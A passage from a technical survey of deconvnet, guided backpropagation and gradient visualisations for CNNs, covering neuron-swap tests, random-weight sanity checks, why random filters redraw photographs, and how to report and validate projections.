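$e$ specifies the neuron directly, and $r$ specifies it indirectly. We chose the photograph because it excites the neuron strongly, so it probably contains the pattern that the neuron detects, and the switches follow the outlines of whatever the photograph contains. A projection that ignored $e$ would still show a dog's face for a dog-face detector. That would be correct, but the search through 50,000 photographs would have found the face, and the deconvnet would have added nothing.

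A long series of convincing pictures therefore doesn't count for much.

### Eight ways to reverse a network

Before they swapped neurons, Mahendran and Vedaldi asked which parts of the backward pass make the pictures look good. They treated the deconvnet as one member of a family. At a pooling layer, the backward pass can either use the switches or put every value at the centre of its region. At a rectifier, it can apply the backward rectifier, the mask, both or neither. Two choices at one step and four at the other give eight reversed networks:

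| Rule at the rectifiers | Unpooling with switches | Unpooling to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Backward rectifier and mask | Guided backpropagation ("DeSaliNet") | Uses masks only |
| Backward rectifier | Deconvnet | Uses no record |
| Mask | Gradient ("SaliNet") | Uses masks only |
| Neither | Uses switches only | Uses no record |

They projected the most active neuron in the last pooling layer for a photograph of a trilobite, a fossil with a ribbed shell. (The text says the network was AlexNet, but the caption says VGG-16.) The edges of the shell appeared only with the backward rectifier. The masks made the result considerably sharper, while the switches helped only slightly. Guided backpropagation with centre unpooling was arguably crisper than the ordinary deconvnet.

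The switches have only a small effect here because guided backpropagation still has the masks. This is consistent with the result from Springenberg and colleagues, whose deconvnet failed completely without switches. The comparison also shows that the backward rectifier contributes most to making a picture look like a photograph, although it takes no information from the photograph itself. The clean edges that may lead a reader to trust a projection therefore come mostly from that rule.

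### Swapping the neuron

In their main experiment, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and kept the record fixed. They made three projections from the last pooling layer, pool5, and three from the class scores, fc8. In each set, the first projection used the most active neuron, the second a random neuron that gave a non-zero image, and the third a random positive mixture of all the neurons. They repeated this for the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and the gradient.

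The three pictures barely differed, especially in the deeper layer. The mixture gives some weight to every neuron in the layer, so it can't represent what any one of them detects, yet it produced nearly the same picture as the most active neuron. Of the three cases, this one counts most against the deconvnet. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that reversed networks "provide poor direct characterizations of neurons, particularly of deep ones".

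The pictures from pool5 and fc8 differed clearly, but mainly in how much of the photograph they covered, which depends on the receptive field and not on anything the network learned.

These are judgements by eye, and the printed comparison uses one photograph. The researchers also did not test the network behind the famous 2013 pictures, Zeiler and Fergus's customised AlexNet, because they could not get a copy. Their own deconvnet pictures were less sharp, and they suspected that the customised network explained the difference.

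We doubt that the original network would have done much better. Its first layer has 290,400 switches, about four times the 27 × 27 × 96 = 69,984 in the standard AlexNet. The extra switches could easily give a sharper picture of the photograph without making it any more specific to the neuron. This is an inference, though, and the swap test on that network would have settled it.

### The five-pixel example with another neuron

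In the earlier example, the image was (1, 2, 0, 3, 4), and the neuron had weights (1, 1) on the pooled map A and (−1, 1) on the pooled map B. We now replace it with a neuron that has weights (−3, 1) on map B and is otherwise the same. A rise in brightness at the left edge of the image inhibits the new neuron three times as strongly as the old one. The new neuron's activation is 2 + 0 − 3 + 3 = 2, compared with 4 for the old one.

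The switches and masks haven't changed. Starting each backward pass from 1, with the tie broken as before, we get:

| Rule | Weights (−1, 1) on map B | Weights (−3, 1) on map B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0, −2, 1, 0) | (3, −2, −2, 1, 0) |
| Deconvnet | (0, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, −1, 0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (0, 1, −2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, −2, 1, 0) |

The two excitatory signals together contribute (0, 1, −2, 1, 0) to the new gradient. The signal of −3 passes through filter B at the first position and adds (3, −3, 0, 0, 0), so the gradient is (3, −2, −2, 1, 0). Multiplying each entry by its pixel value and summing gives 3 − 4 + 0 + 3 + 0 = 2, which matches the new activation.

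The other two rules set the −3 to zero, just as they did the −1. They would also zero a weight of −4.9, at which the neuron is barely active. Many neurons that respond differently to the left edge therefore share one projection.

Some changes to the neuron do change the deconvnet's projection. If we go back to the first neuron and raise its second weight on map B from 1 to 2, the projection becomes (0, 1, −2, 1, 0). In a network with so few layers, the excitatory weights still affect the projection, and the swap test fails only for neurons that differ in their inhibition. The picture can therefore change even when the record is fixed. The gradient uses the same switches, plus the masks, and it also changes with the neuron.

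### How much of the photograph is in the record

Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the information in the record by training networks to recover the photograph from it. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) introduced the method in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, where they trained a second network to predict an image from the activations of one layer. Training minimises the squared error over many photographs, so the output approaches the average of all the natural images that could have produced those activations, and details that the activations don't determine come out blurred.

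Mahendran and Vedaldi gave such networks parts of the forward-pass record as additional input. With both masks and switches, the reconstruction error on validation images was 15% lower than with switches alone and 46% lower than with masks alone. Switches alone gave an error 36% lower than masks alone. If we set the error with masks to 100, the three results are:

| Additional input | Relative error |
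|---|---|
| Masks | 100 |
| Switches | 64 |
| Masks and switches | 54 |

The switches therefore carry more information than the masks, and the deconvnet uses only the switches. Adding the masks brings a smaller gain, presumably because the two overlap. If the largest value in a pooling region is positive, the unit that produced it must also be active.

This order is the reverse of the one for sharpness, where the masks mattered more than the switches. The two experiments measure different things, because an inversion network learns to decode the positions it receives, whereas a backward pass only puts values at them. The inversion figures show how much information about the photograph the record contains, not how much of it reaches a projection. They also lack a baseline, since there is no error figure for an inversion network without the record.

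Dosovitskiy and Brox had found something similar in the activations. They took the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet, replaced every non-zero activation with the same positive number, and reconstructed the image. This hardly changed the reconstruction, while setting a random half of the activations to zero degraded it more. Virtually all the layer's information about the image was in the pattern of active units, which a rectifier mask records. This matters for the gradient and guided backpropagation, which use this mask, but not for the deconvnet.

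### The comparison with Fourier phase

The record contains positions but no strengths, and Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this with keeping only the phases of an image's Fourier transform. The transform describes the image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its peaks lie. It is well known that we can still recognise the edges in an image if we keep the phases and replace all the amplitudes with random ones.

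Moving a wave is the same as changing its phase. A wave $A\cos(\omega x + \theta)$ shifts by $-\Delta\theta/\omega$ when its phase increases by $\Delta\theta$. For a wave that repeats every 8 pixels, $\omega = 2\pi/8$, so a quarter-turn of phase moves it by 2 pixels, and a half-turn moves it by 4 pixels, which swaps its light and dark parts.

In a reversed network, the switches fix the positions of the signals and the backward rectifier fixes their sign. If $y$ is a unit's rectified activation and $\hat x$ is the signal that the backward pass sends on from it, both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation guarantee that $y\hat x \ge 0$, so a signal never swaps a filter's light and dark parts. Guided backpropagation also guarantees that $\hat x = 0$ wherever $y = 0$. The choice of neuron affects only the strengths of the signals, which correspond to the random amplitudes. To illustrate this,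 Mahendran and Vedaldi put random positive inputs into both reversed networks and got pictures that resembled the image with random amplitudes.

The analogy with Fourier phase explains how a picture can look right while the strengths in it mean little. It is only approximate, because Fourier phase depends on the image alone, while the deconvnet's switches also depend on filters the network has learned. It also doesn't explain why the strengths have so little effect. Randomizing the amplitudes preserves an image's edges but visibly changes the image, whereas swapping a deep neuron changed almost nothing.

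### Why different neurons give the same picture

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) studied layer-wise relevance propagation, a related method that distributes a neuron's activation among the units below it. They argued that the masks and switches recorded during the forward pass let the same units receive a signal whichever class the method starts from, so the same pixels are highlighted. They extended this explanation to the deconvnet, the gradient and guided backpropagation.

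The argument shows where a signal can go but not how strong it will be there, and two pictures can be non-zero at the same pixels yet look nothing alike. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) reject the explanation that masks and switches are the cause. We think they are right, because if this recorded information were the cause, the problem should be at least as bad for the gradient, which uses more of it than the deconvnet does.

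The backward rectifier is the better suspect. Suppose two neurons have independent random weights, centred on zero, on a wide layer below them. We can compare the signals they send down by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two signals have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. It is close to 0 at first. The backward rectifier then deletes the negative values from both signals. Everything left is positive, so the two signals now have something in common, and their similarity rises to 1/π, or about 0.32. If the similarity is ρ at one layer, another set of random weights and another backward rectifier change it to

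$$\rho' = \frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)\Big),$$

which is always larger than ρ until ρ reaches 1. Starting from unrelated neurons, we get:

| Starting point | Backward rectifiers that mix signals | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 of AlexNet | 1 | 0.32 |
| Layer 5 of AlexNet | 4 | 0.68 |
| Class score of AlexNet | 7 | 0.81 |
| Class score of VGG-16 | 15 | 0.92 |

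A mask, by contrast, deletes the same entries from both signals regardless of their sign, so it creates no common part and the similarity stays near 0. This calculation ignores pooling and assumes random weights, so we shouldn't expect its numbers to hold in a trained network. But it reproduces the pattern Mahendran and Vedaldi saw, in which deeper neurons give more similar pictures.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in trained networks with a numerical version of the swap test. They started the backward pass from two random vectors instead of two neurons and computed the cosine similarity of the signals at each layer, using 200 validation images and five random vectors per image. Apart from DeepLIFT and a rule closely related to the gradient, the methods they measured reached a similarity of at least 0.99. They proved that the signals converge for some of these methods, because a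 long product of matrices without negative entries turns every starting vector into nearly the same pattern. The proof doesn't cover the deconvnet, whose rectifier makes the backward pass nonlinear.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, offer a reason specific to fully connected layers. They plotted a histogram of the weights for each of two neurons from the first fully connected layer of a trained VGG-16. Both histograms were narrow bell curves of nearly the same shape, and the paper concludes that the two neurons must have nearly the same projection. The histograms alone don't show this, since the weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have identical histograms but opposite effects. The conclusion is plausible only with the backward rectifier and many weights, because each lower unit then receives a sum of many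 positive contributions and the differences between neurons average out.

The evidence on the gradient is mixed. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged by eye that gradient maps also hardly changed, whereas Nie and colleagues switched class scores and measured much larger distances between gradient maps than between deconvnet pictures. Both findings can be true, because a viewer of a fuzzy map mostly notices where the values are large, and that depends heavily on which units were active. In the five-pixel example, the two gradients have a cosine similarity of only 0.77, but they are large in roughly the same region.

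So the switches make a deconvnet picture change with the photograph, and the backward rectifiers are probably the main reason it doesn't change with the neuron.

### What the deconvnet may still add

A defender of the method can accept all this and argue more modestly that the projection only has to show which part of the patch matters, because the search has already found a photograph that represents the neuron. For this purpose, the projection need not be unique to the neuron.

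The picture needs to be stronger in some places than in others, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the deconvnet's response was nearly uniform in deep layers of VGG-16. The picture from the last pooling layer seemed to concentrate on one area only because of the shape of the receptive field. The gradient and guided backpropagation emphasised foreground objects such as people's faces, but they emphasised the same objects whichever neuron was selected. The same paper's segmentation benchmark also counts against using the deconvnet to locate objects.

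The claim is more credible for some cases, such as the grass in Zeiler and Fergus's fifth layer, where the foreground objects largely disappeared from the projections. A swap test would be very informative there. We would keep the same nine photographs and switches, and project a few other fifth-layer neurons at the same positions. The preference for grass would belong to the feature map if the objects returned, but it would be an effect of the photographs and the switches if the grass dominated every time.

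Pictures from lower layers are also more likely to change with the neuron. The similarity between neurons was weaker in pool5 than in fc8, and a signal from the second layer loses only one set of inhibitory signals before it reaches the first-layer filters. We expect second-layer pictures to pass the swap test and third-layer pictures to do reasonably well. The published experiment doesn't include either layer, so anyone who relies on such a picture should run the test.

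### How to report a projection

Sarpong and Commey recommend publishing a heatmap together with the assumptions behind it. For a deconvnet picture, a reader needs the layer, feature map and position, the neuron's activation, the rules for unpooling and rectifying, and the starting value. None of that reveals whether the picture depends on the neuron, so we recommend printing control pictures as well:

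- **Controls from the same photograph.** Show at least one other active neuron, one silent neuron and one random positive mixture, all at the same position and with the same record. Choose them at random and say so.
- **One scale for all of them.** Divide each projection by its own root-mean-square value, then convert them all to colours in the same way.
- **A number as well as pictures.** Give the average similarity over many photographs and many controls, because a single row of pictures is easy to select.

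The choice of similarity measure needs some care. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses two measures, which can disagree sharply. The rank correlation of the absolute values measures whether both maps put the pixels in the same order of importance, and the correlation between histograms of edge directions measures whether the maps have the same local structure. When the paper compared maps from intact and randomised networks, two methods that divide the photograph into patches had a low rank correlation on some networks but an edge correlation of about 0.86, because the outlines of the patches came from the photograph. Absolute values also lose the direction of an edge, so for a deconvnet picture we would add an ordinary correlation of the signed values.

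Any similarity measure should cover only the receptive field. Structural similarity (SSIM), which Sixt and colleagues used, averages a score over small windows, and a window that is blank in both pictures scores a perfect 1. The receptive field of a fifth-layer neuron in Zeiler and Fergus's network covers 39% of the photograph. If two projections score 0.5 inside it, the score for the whole image is about 0.61 × 1 + 0.39 × 0.5 = 0.8, which makes two quite different pictures seem nearly identical.

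It is tempting to subtract a control and show only what remains. Gu and colleagues do this for class scores. They make one map for the chosen class and a second map for its opposite, for example by spreading the same score evenly over all the other classes, and keep the positive part of the difference:

$$R_{\text{contrast}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}}).$$

They suggest the same approach for neurons in intermediate layers, and for other backward methods if we normalise the two maps first. The approach removes the outline of the photograph that both maps share and leaves whatever is specific to the neuron.

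Subtracting one neuron's map from another's may leave very little. Sixt and colleagues compared the maps for a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel on one photograph, using a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. With both maps scaled to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of the difference (the sum of its absolute values) was 0.000371. They argue that subtraction does not fix the underlying fault. Once rescaled for printing, such a small difference looks as strong as any other picture, so a difference picture should always come with its size relative to the original projection. For the two neurons in the five-pixel example, the deconvnet's difference picture would be blank, even though one of them is three times as sensitive to the left edge.

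## Testing whether the picture depends on what the network learned

The swap test changes the neuron but leaves the rest of the network's trained weights unchanged. A more drastic test replaces all the network's weights with random numbers. The network can then no longer recognise anything, so a picture that stays the same can't be evidence of something the network had learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a procedure:

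1. Make a picture for one photograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random values, run the photograph forwards again and make a new picture.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new picture with the original.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomises a trained network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output, in a test called cascading randomisation. It also randomises single layers while keeping the others trained, to show which layers the picture depends on. A separate test trains a new network on images with shuffled labels. That network can only memorise its labels, so its pictures should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels if the method reveals anything about how images relate to labels.

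The random values can be drawn from a normal distribution, or they can be the layer's own trained weights in shuffled order, an option that *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) mentions. In a network without biases, the overall size of the random weights affects only the picture's brightness, because it doesn't change the switches or the rectifier masks.

Passing the test is only weak evidence that a picture reflects what the network learned. A random network's weights determine its gradient map, which looks like noise, so changing the weights changes the map completely. Failing is more informative, and we can derive by hand how the deconvnet fails.

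### Why random filters can redraw a photograph

Nie and colleagues gave a photograph of a tabby cat to a VGG-16 network with random weights. The deconvnet picture reproduced the cat in fine detail, more completely than the picture from a trained VGG-16. They begin their explanation with a much smaller network, which has one convolutional layer, a rectifier and a fully connected layer that computes the class scores.

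Take one patch of the photograph and write it as a list $y$ of $p$ numbers. Let $w$ be a filter whose $p$ weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. We can split the filter into a part that points along the patch and a part at right angles to it:

$$w = a\,\hat y + w_\perp, \qquad \hat y = \frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}, \qquad a = w\cdot\hat y.$$

Normal weights spread equally in all directions, so $a$ and $w_\perp$ are independent and both average zero. The filter responds positively to the patch exactly when $a > 0$, and this condition doesn't involve $w_\perp$. Among the filters that respond, $w_\perp$ therefore still averages zero, but $a$ no longer does:

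$$\mathbb E[\,w \mid w\cdot y > 0\,] = \mathbb E[\,a \mid a > 0\,]\;\hat y = c\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\hat y \approx 0.8\,c\,\hat y.$$

The average of the responding filters is thus a copy of the patch, although no single filter looks like it.

Eight two-pixel filters are enough to show this: (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (1, −1). For the patch (2, 1), the filters that respond positively are (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, −1), which add up to (3, 1). For the patch (1, 2), the filters that respond positively add up to (1, 3). Both sums have the brighter pixel in the right place. Without selecting filters by their response, the sum of all eight would be (0, 0) for any patch.

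A backward pass multiplies each filter by the signal that returns to it before adding them up. In a random network, these signals are also independent random numbers with a mean of zero, because they come from the random weights of the layer above. Whether the patch reappears depends on what the rule at the rectifiers keeps:

| Rule | Signals kept | Filters kept | Average contribution of a filter |
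|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | positive and negative | only those that responded | 0, because the signals cancel |
| Deconvnet without pooling | positive | all | 0, because the filters cancel |
| Guided backpropagation | positive | only those that responded | $\frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\hat y \approx 0.16\,c^2\,\hat y$ |

Guided backpropagation redraws the patch because it makes both selections. The overlapping patches add up to a copy of the whole photograph. The starting class score affects only the random signals, which average out when there are enough filters, so every class gives the same copy.

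The formula uses $\hat y$ instead of $y$, so it reproduces every patch at the same strength, whether the patch was bright or dark in the photograph. Nie and colleagues assume that all patches have the same length $\lVert y\rVert$, which would make the copy exact apart from its overall brightness. In a real photograph the lengths differ, so the copy should even out the differences in brightness between patches.

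### Max pooling makes the selection for the deconvnet

Without pooling, the deconvnet has no information about which filters responded, so its picture of a random network is noise. With a max pooling layer after the rectifier, the switches return each filter's signal to the place where that filter responded most strongly. Each patch then receives signals mostly from filters that responded to it, and the sum of these filters redraws the patch as before.

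This works only approximately. If the four responses in a 2 × 2 region were independent, at least one would be positive in 15 cases out of 16. Neighbouring patches overlap, so their responses tend to have the same sign and the real proportion is lower. When no response is positive, the switch still records a position, and the deconvnet adds a filter that doesn't match the photograph, as it did for the tied region in the five-pixel example. The switch also keeps only one response when several are positive. Nie and colleagues suggest that these errors explain the texture-like patterns they saw in deconvnet pictures but not in guided ones.

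The same argument applies to deeper random networks. Nie and colleagues show that the signal reaching the first layer is still approximately a set of independent random numbers with mean zero. This approximation ignores the similarity between neurons that builds up over several backward rectifiers, but that similarity would only make the pictures depend less on the neuron.

### Random networks in practice

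Nie and colleagues checked the predictions with the photograph of the cat. Their small convolutional network had 256 filters of 7 × 7 × 3 weights and a stride of 2.

| Network with random weights | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, no pooling | noise | noise | recognisable |
| One convolutional layer, max pooling | noise | recognisable | recognisable |
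| One fully connected hidden layer, 4,096 units | noise | noise | noise |
| VGG-16 | noise | recognisable in fine detail | recognisable in fine detail |

The second row matters most for the deconvnet. Adding a pooling layer changed the deconvnet's output from noise to a picture of a cat, even though the network's weights were random in both cases and it had learned nothing. Springenberg and colleagues had seen the deconvnet fail without switches in a trained network, and the derivation gives a reason for that failure. Nie and colleagues repeated the comparison for VGG-16 on four more photographs and got the same result.

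The fully connected network fails because each of its filters covers the entire photograph. Recovering a patch of $p$ numbers with an error of $\epsilon$ takes roughly $p/\epsilon^2$ filters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For an error of 0.1, a network with 3 × 3 × 3 filters needs a few thousand of them, while one whose filters cover all 224 × 224 × 3 numbers would need about 15 million.

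Nie and colleagues then shrank the photograph to 64 × 64 pixels for the fully connected network and increased its hidden layer to 70,000 units. Guided pictures improved as the layer grew, but even the largest network gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with only 64 filters. They concluded that small filters and the backward rectifier are the two main causes of clear pictures.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The formula requires about 1.2 million units for the smaller photograph, so the fully connected network's 70,000 are too few by a factor of 18. It also requires 14,700 filters of 7 × 7 × 3, so the convolutional network's 64 are too few by a factor of 230. The convolutional network makes up some of this shortfall because between 9 and 16 patches cover each pixel, and their errors partly cancel. Its picture also had 12 times as many pixels, so the viewer's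 eye could average over more of them. The conclusion about small filters still looks right, because a fully connected network that recovered a full-size photograph would be impractically large.

### What training changes

The derivation requires filters whose directions are spread evenly, but those of trained filters are not. Most first-layer filters in a trained network detect edges or patches of colour, so a patch that matches none of them produces little or no response and disappears from the picture. Higher layers remove more patches in the same way. Nie and colleagues therefore call the result *partial* image recovery. The remaining patches reappear in their original positions, and the rest of the photograph is missing.

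To find out which layers do the removing, they mixed trained and random weights in VGG-16. They made these pictures with guided backpropagation only:

- **Trained weights up to a given layer, random weights above it.** The more convolutional layers had trained weights, the more of the background disappeared. Once the trained weights reached the first layer of the fifth and last convolutional block, training the fully connected layers as well changed almost nothing.
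- **Trained weights everywhere except in one layer.** Randomising the first convolutional layer made the picture blurry. Randomising a layer in the third block gave a clean picture with much of the background still there, and randomising a layer in the fifth block gave a clean picture without it.

The picture depends on training, but mainly on the training of the lower and middle layers. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that the recovery is "unrelated to the network decisions", because the patches that survive also supply the activations from which the network computes its class scores. The experiments support the weaker claim that the picture barely depends on how the upper layers use those activations.

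A picture from a trained network can also look deceptively like an edge map. Nie and colleagues compared guided pictures with the output of a simple edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it. The two looked similar at first glance, but the guided pictures left out some background edges that the detector kept. Those missing edges are the best sign in the picture that the network learned something, and a reader who looks only at the object in the middle will overlook them.

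In ResNet-50, the pictures also had a grid-like texture, with both random and trained weights. Nie and colleagues attributed the texture to the skip connections but left the analysis to future work. The strides are one likely source, because some of ResNet-50's shortcuts use 1 × 1 filters with a stride of 2, and their transposed filters reach only one position in four.

### The picture hardly changes with the class

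If the upper layers make little difference, the deconvnet should give nearly the same picture for every class. Nie and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they chose two classes at random, projected both class scores and measured the distance between the two normalised pictures. The average distance was small for both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, and much larger for the gradient. In the trained VGG-16, the deconvnet's distance was slightly larger than guided backpropagation's.

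The gradient's larger distance can't show that it highlights the pixels that matter to each class, although they read it that way. The distance was also large in the *random* VGG-16, which had not learned any class, because two unrelated noise patterns are always far apart. The small distances are stronger evidence, since a picture that is the same for two classes can't explain why the network scored one higher than the other.

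Sixt and colleagues confirmed the result with a different measure. For each of 200 photographs, they used the structural similarity score (SSIM) to compare the picture for the correct class with the picture for a random class. The deconvnet and the other methods in its group scored very close to 1, while the methods outside the group, including the gradient, scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

They also suggest that few users had noticed because ImageNet photographs usually contain a single object, so a picture that highlights the object looks right for the correct class. The fault becomes visible only if someone asks for the picture of a class that isn't in the photograph, or uses a photograph with two objects.

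#### The altered panda

A change to the photograph too small for a person to see can also change the class the network predicts. Nie and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a tiny fixed amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. The trained VGG-16 then classified a photograph of a panda as a "busby", a tall fur hat.

The gradient map changed considerably between the two photographs, but the deconvnet and guided pictures stayed almost the same, and both still showed a panda. We should expect this from a method that mostly copies the photograph, because the alteration had not changed the visible content.

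The experiment used one photograph and changed both the pixels and the starting class. The deconvnet hardly reacts to the starting class, so the new information is that the alteration also left the switches similar enough to give the same picture. Someone trying to find out why the network classified the photograph as a hat would have learned nothing from that picture. Similarly, if a tiny alteration made a single deep neuron strongly active, its projection would probably look as ordinary as before, and only the activation would reveal that something was wrong.

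### Larger randomisation tests

Adebayo and colleagues tested guided backpropagation but not the deconvnet. Their results are relevant because both methods use the backward rectifier. They ran the cascading test on Inception v3, an ImageNet network they randomised in 17 stages, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes.

The gradient map changed as the weights were randomised, but the guided picture did not change in any of the networks, "regardless of model degradation". Guided pictures of an X-ray were virtually indistinguishable whether they came from a network trained to estimate a child's age from the bones or from a completely random copy of it.

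Part of this result is wrong. Sixt and colleagues repeated the cascade and got different guided pictures. They confirmed that a bug in the earlier code had kept the pictures identical when the randomisation reached the early layers. The corrected finding, that guided pictures do not depend on the *later* layers, agrees with Nie and colleagues, who got a blurry picture after randomising the first layer. The X-ray comparison is also doubtful, because every layer of that network was random and the same bug may have affected the result.

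Sixt and colleagues ran the cascade on the deconvnet itself, again with 200 photographs. In VGG-16, one group of methods had similarities close to 1 even after the randomisation had passed the fully connected layers and reached the convolutional ones. They found the same division into two groups in ResNet-50. The deconvnet fails the test, as do guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. Of the methods with modified rules, only DeepLIFT passes. It compares the activations with those for a reference image and allows positive and negative contributions to interact during the backward pass.

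For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. The guided picture of a handwritten 0 changed, but most of the digit still had positive values, and a viewer could easily have accepted the picture as an explanation.

A viewer can make the same mistake with methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3 in stages, the outline of a bird remained visible in these pictures through several stages because the gradient was multiplied by the photograph. But the rank correlation with the original picture, calculated with the signs included, fell to about zero almost immediately. Judging the pictures by eye or comparing absolute values would have missed how much had changed.

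*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also reports that an untrained edge detector produces masks strikingly similar to some explanations, and it works through an example of a network that behaves like an edge detector. The network applies a single 3 × 3 filter, rectifies the result and adds up the whole feature map. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform area this pattern is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant and changes only at an edge.

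The gradient gave noise in Nie and colleagues' random networks but not in that example, because the signals sent back were different. Summing a feature map sends +1 back to every unit, so a backward rectifier has no negative signals to remove, and the gradient and guided backpropagation are the same. In both papers, the photograph appears when only positive signals return to the units it activated.

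### Replies to the test

One objection is that the outcome depends on the photographs. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replaced the usual single-object images with ones containing two objects, and trained one model to name the first object and another to name the second. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, since they highlighted the object that determined the label and their pictures differed visibly from those of a random network.

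This is a fair correction to the claim that guided pictures contain nothing the network learned, but it doesn't show that they explain a particular output. The two models were trained separately, so they can differ in every layer, and a model that never needs the second object can learn to filter it out early, which is still partial image recovery. To challenge the finding about the upper layers, we would need to take one network that recognises both objects and test whether the picture moves from one to the other when we change the starting class.

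*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradient unmodified reacts to randomisation, but noted that results can depend on the randomisation technique.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) proved in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that the recovery result doesn't require normally distributed weights. It is enough that the filters point equally in all directions, which is also all that the derivation above needs. In VGG-16, non-normal weights that met this condition gave guided pictures that matched the photograph as well as those from normal weights. Drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which favours some directions over others, gave a clearly worse match and distorted the colours.

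Deleting weights in the upper layers removed much more of the guided picture than randomising them did. In this test, fully connected layers kept only 0.25% of their inputs, and convolutional layers kept only the first row and column of each filter. Randomising weights is therefore unusually mild damage for this method, because a large random layer still passes back a signal that resembles its input.

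Zheng and colleagues conclude that the pictures show the input information that the network uses for its decision, and that we shouldn't read them as scores for how important each pixel is. The advice about scores is good, but the claim about the decision is too strong, since a patch can pass through all the convolutional layers and still have no influence on the winning class. It would be safer to say that the pictures show information that reaches the upper layers.

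Their theory doesn't cover the deconvnet. It applies to rules that start from the gradient and remove only terms that lower the dot product of the result and the input. In the five-pixel example, guided backpropagation gave a higher dot product than the gradient, as the theory requires, but the deconvnet gave a lower one. With max pooling, the deconvnet behaves approximately like a method the theory covers, but no one has proved how closely.

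In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey include failed sanity checks among the problems that follow from a method's assumptions. This fits the deconvnet, which fails because of its design, so a more careful implementation would not fix it.

### From class scores to single neurons

Almost all of this evidence comes from class scores, and some of it doesn't include the deconvnet:

| Experiment | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
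|---|---|---|
| Random networks with and without pooling (Nie and colleagues) | yes | yes |
| Two random classes, 10,000 photographs (Nie and colleagues) | yes | yes |
| Altered panda (Nie and colleagues) | yes | yes |
| 70,000 hidden units; partly trained VGG-16 (Nie and colleagues) | no | yes |
| Random weights and shuffled labels (Adebayo and colleagues) | no | yes |
| Random weights and random classes, 200 photographs (Sixt and colleagues) | yes | yes |
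| Deleted weights and other random distributions (Zheng and colleagues) | no | yes |

A class score is the worst case for the method, because its signal passes through more backward rectifiers than the signal from a neuron in a middle layer.

The recovery argument is also weaker for lower layers. A second-layer neuron in Zeiler and Fergus's network sends signals to 96 first-layer filters, each covering a patch of 147 pixel values. Because there are fewer filters than pixel values, the average over the filters stays rough, and much of that roughness depends on which filters the neuron weights heavily. This is another reason to expect second-layer pictures to be specific to the neuron.

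Zheng and colleagues found some evidence for this using guided backpropagation in VGG-16. They projected the strongest 10% of a layer's activations, then the weakest 10% of its positive activations, and measured how well each picture matched the photograph. The match differed noticeably between the two groups in the lower layers, but the difference disappeared in the higher layers.

Running the weight test on a single neuron requires some changes. The layers above the neuron play no part in its projection, so randomising them does nothing, and the cascade has to start at the neuron's own layer. For a fifth-layer neuron in Zeiler and Fergus's network, it has three stages:

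1. **Randomise layer 5.** This replaces the neuron with a random one and is a form of the swap test.
2. **Randomise layers 4 and 3 as well.** The switches of layers 2 and 1 stay exactly the same, because they depend only on the weights of those two layers. If the picture survives, the training of the upper three layers contributed nothing visible to it.
3. **Randomise layers 2 and 1.** The switches now change, so we have to run the photograph forwards again. If the outlines survive even this, they come from the photograph and the pooling, and not from any filter that the network learned.

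As in the swap test, the position stays fixed and the backward pass starts from 1. Repeating each stage with several random draws guards against an unusual one. The output of a simple edge detector on the same patch is a useful extra control. If the trained projection resembles the edge map as closely as it resembles the randomised projections, nothing in it can be attributed to the neuron.

The shuffled-label test has no equivalent for single neurons. Two networks trained separately don't have matching neurons, so feature map 17 in one has no particular relation to feature map 17 in the other. Their projections would differ even if both networks had learned from the correct labels.

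## Testing the picture by changing the image

Swapping the neuron and randomising the weights show whether a projection depends on the things it should depend on. Neither test shows whether the projection is correct. For that, we need a separate measurement of what the neuron responds to in the photograph, and the simplest is to cover part of the photograph and see what happens to the activation:

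1. Run the photograph through the network, record the neuron's activation $a(x)$ and make its projection.
2. Put a small cover over one corner of the neuron's receptive field, run the altered photograph forwards and record the same neuron's activation again.
3. Move the cover by a fixed step and repeat until it has crossed the whole field.
4. For each covered region $R$, compute the drop $D(R) = a(x) - a(x_R)$, where $x_R$ is the photograph with the cover over $R$.
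5. Add up the absolute values of the projection inside each region and compare the totals with the drops, for example by rank correlation.

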